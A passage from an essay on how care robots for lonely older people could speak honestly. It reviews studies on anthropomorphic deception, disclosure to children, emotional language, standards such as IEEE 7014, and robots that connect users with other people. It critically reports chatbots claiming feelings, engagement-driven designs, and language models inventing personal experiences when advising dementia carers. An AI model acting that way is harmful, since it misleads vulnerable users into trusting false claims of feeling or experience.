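A stricter rule would forbid the robot to talk as if it had a mind. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, sort machines into four levels according to how human they claim to be. At Level 0, a machine makes no such claim. At Level 1, it has some humanlike features but is open about being a machine, which Babel and colleagues think should be standard for most uses. At Level 2, it talks as though it had intentions, like an exercise coach that says, "I believe in you!" At Level 3, it claims to have feelings or a lasting self. Babel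 and colleagues would allow Level 3 only in rare cases with prior consent, such as keeping a suicidal person talking until human help arrives.

The levels are useful for spotting claims that designers make without thinking. But Babel and colleagues treat "I" as a possible claim to agency, and even "I think" as deceptive when a chatbot uses it. By that standard, "I can't hear you from the bedroom" looks suspicious, although it is true and she needs to know it. "This unit's microphone does not cover the bedroom" is harder to follow and no more honest. *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* (2020) argues that making a robot transparent is in tension with letting people understand it as if it had a mind. It seems reasonable to allow "I noticed" and "I'll check" when they describe something the robot does, and to rule out "I worried" because it doesn't.

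Babel and colleagues also suggest that a vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" can return to Level 1 by adding that it was joking and can't love things. That works for a joke, but it would be a strange way to treat someone who is ill, because the robot would offer comfort and then take it back. It would be simpler for the robot not to claim the feeling at all.

"I care about you" is the hardest phrase to judge. Engineers who designed the robot to notice her needs and put them first might say that "I care" just describes this design, much as a thermostat's makers could say that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees. Even on that reading, the sentence is true only if the robot does put her first. If the company has weighted long chats so heavily that the robot puts them ahead of dealing with the water on her kitchen floor, it doesn't care about her even in the engineers' sense.

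If the robot does put her first, "I care about you" is true in the engineers' sense but may still mislead her. Most people who hear those words at home will think that someone minds what happens to them. A speaker who knows this can't make the sentence honest by privately meaning something else. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire might one day give engineers grounds for saying that a robot literally cares, but she probably won't have that theory in mind.

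The robot could instead say, "I'm set up to check whether you've eaten, and to put that before anything else I do." This is less touching, but her daughter can check whether it is true. If the woman asks whether the robot cares about her, it should say that it has no feelings as far as anyone knows, and then tell her what it does for her.

### Whether disclosure works

Critics may object that this careful wording will make little difference, because people react to a robot's voice and gaze whatever it tells them. Some evidence supports them. *Here's looking at you, robot* (2023) reports that people's trust in a robot after a moral debate was related to changes in how much of a mind it seemed to have, but not to its transparency cues. People paid attention mainly to its gaze and speech.

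Experiments with children give a more mixed picture. In earlier studies, children who had watched someone program a robot, or had learned how it worked, still believed that it had feelings and free will. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, suspected that those studies had disclosed the wrong thing, because children can accept that something is a machine and still think it has a mind. The researchers instead told children that the robot lacked human psychological capacities.

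In their experiment, 144 Dutch schoolchildren aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with Nao, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. She told half the children what Nao lacked, explaining for instance that someone had put the story into its computer beforehand and that robots can say only what is in their computer. She talked to the others about something else, such as the creatures in fairy tales. Nao said exactly the same things to both groups. The children then answered questions on five-point scales.

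| What the children rated | Average without the explanations | Average with them |
|---|---|---|
| Nao has humanlike mental capacities | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Trust in Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The children's beliefs changed a lot, and their trust fell somewhat. The small difference in closeness was not statistically significant. An honest designer would hope for something close to this result, since the children seem to have enjoyed Nao's company nearly as much without believing that it had a mind. However, 14 explanations in 12 minutes is far more than anyone would tolerate at home, and some of the questions closely matched what the experimenter had just told the children.

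The disclosure seems to damage the relationship more when the robot makes it. *Transparent robots* (2023) describes a later Amsterdam experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10, in which the robot told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. These children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less.

In the earlier experiment, trust meant believing that Nao was kind and honest. A robot has no kindness, so part of the fall in trust seems to correct a mistaken belief. But admitting what it lacks should, if anything, make a robot seem more honest. When people trust a robot less for admitting this, its maker has a commercial reason to avoid the admission. The participants were all children who met Nao for a few minutes, and an older person who has lived with a robot for years may react quite differently.

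These results also suggest a partial answer to the objection. A good explanation may change what people believe even if it doesn't change their automatic reactions. Berzuk and colleagues, who are pessimistic about disclosure, accept that a social robot will always seem more alive than it is. They suggest limiting the false impression to matters that have little effect on the person's decisions. By that standard, a cheerful voice might be acceptable, but the robot shouldn't turn its head towards the bedroom as if it could hear her there.

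The factual reply also depends less on disclosure than the worried one, because it contains no claim of worry to correct afterwards. The robot's voice may still suggest concern, so some correction may be needed.

### What plain speech might take away

A different objection is that emotional expression comforts people, so a robot without it may be honest but less helpful to someone who is lonely. Lim and Yalçin review several older experiments that support this. In one, people strongly preferred an empathic virtual health counsellor to a neutral one. In another, people playing a game against a character called MAX were most irritated when it showed no emotion, though they also found it odd when it cheered because they had won. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites research in which sympathetic remarks from a health chatbot made people feel more supported.

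More recent results are less favourable to emotional language. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) used a language model to simulate 2,240 conversations between users and chatbots. In most of them, the chatbot had been told to show a companionable behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming emotions of its own. The researchers then asked 628 Americans, and later 3,646 people in four countries, to rate the chatbots. In both studies, companionable behaviour made people like the chatbot less and trust its competence less. The effects were larger among women and older people.

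This surprised the researchers, and it should worry companies that assume older customers want affection from a machine. But the raters were reading somebody else's conversation, which can make intimacy look embarrassing. The average also combines very different remarks, from telling someone that her tiredness is normal after a hard week to claiming to be in love with her.

People may react differently to a chatbot's empathetic language. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) quotes one participant who found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying, and another who knew the chatbot was a bot but said "it still felt like it was trying to be understanding".

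A robot can also speak warmly without claiming to feel. In *EmojiVoice* (2025), people watched a short scripted conversation with a robot helper. An expressive voice and a merely pleasant one both made a better social impression than a neutral voice, which participants thought sounded tired. So a flat voice doesn't guarantee honesty either, because people can hear tiredness that the robot doesn't have.

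Neither these experiments nor the 2026 study of the expressive and motionless Peppers compared a robot that claims to feel with one that says it doesn't. It is also unclear how much of the comfort a robot gives comes from its emotional language. According to *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a review of research on older people, researchers don't yet know which features of conversational agents create a sense of companionship. Much of it could come from having something in the room that answers, remembers the stomach ache and asks about it at three, all of which a factual robot would still do.

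Some people will still miss the affectionate phrases. If the woman understands what they are and wants them anyway, the company could let her switch them on. It shouldn't switch them on for her, or use them when she is deciding whether to renew her subscription.

### Voluntary standards

Several sets of guidelines address robots that display emotion, but companies don't have to follow them unless a contract or law requires it. The best known are the Principles of Robotics, which a group of academics drew up in 2010 under the EPSRC, a British research funder. The fourth principle, which the World Economic Forum (2016) quotes, is that designers shouldn't make robots that exploit vulnerable users by deceiving them, and that robots' "machine nature should be transparent".

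That may still allow a robot to tell a lonely man it missed him, since the robot is plainly a machine and may not be exploiting him. The results with children suggest that telling people a robot is a machine isn't enough. People also need to know which human capacities it lacks.

BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016, lists deception among the ethical hazards of robots. Designers are supposed to assess the risk and reduce it, as they would for a sharp edge or a hot surface. This approach is practical and lets a hospital treat a robot cat differently from a talking companion. But much depends on who does the assessment, since a company may sincerely believe that its customers like a robot to say it missed them.

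IEEE 7014, which an international engineering body published in 2024, is the most relevant standard. It sets out ethical considerations for designing and using systems with "emulated empathy", meaning those that detect people's emotional states, respond to them or simulate emotions themselves. A care home could help enforce such standards by refusing to buy a robot until the maker shows how it has applied them. The home could also ask the maker for a list of everything the robot says about itself.

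### Sending people back to one another

Some of what a lonely person needs can only come from other people, and an honest robot can help her reach them, for example by offering to ring her daughter. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, studied a small humanoid, BOCCO emo, among lonely people aged 65 or older who lived alone in and around Tokyo. The robot reminded them of daily tasks and also put them in conversation with relatives or human operators.

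This matters most when someone wants to hear from a person who has been through the same thing. In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared replies that carers of people with dementia gave one another online with replies from three language models instructed to respond like peers. The carers wrote about their own mothers and husbands. The models used "I" and similar words far less often, but they sometimes invented experiences, like the one in the title. A carer deciding whether to move a husband into a home might give such a remark a lot of weight because it seems to come from someone who has made that decision.

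Goel and colleagues recommend that these systems offer support without claiming experience, share real carers' stories and cite the source, and direct people to other carers when they need someone with experience. The woman's robot could do the same with grief. It can't say it knows what losing a husband is like, but if it knows that two widows go to the lunch club on Thursdays, it could tell her.

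A robot can also help people get on with each other. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe an experiment based on written scenarios, in which a robot summarised a patient's progress for a healthcare provider. When the robot emphasised the patient's choices and difficulties instead of their compliance, readers thought the patient was more competent and honest. The researchers also suggest that a robot could remind people talking to someone with Parkinson's disease to pay attention to the person's words instead of their stiffened face. In both cases, the robot uses sympathetic language to help someone else understand the patient, without needing to claim any sympathy of its own.

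Relatives who look after people with dementia have asked for similar help. Some wanted a robot that would play a favourite song and invite them both to dance. They also wanted it to act as a neutral third party and get the person to exercise or give up unhealthy food when they didn't want to. A robot that does this is not really neutral, and the person still has a right to refuse.

The main obstacle is probably commercial. If the robot rings the woman's daughter and the two talk for an hour, a company that measures success by conversations with its robot will score that afternoon poorly. The company could instead count the woman's conversations with other people, if she agrees.
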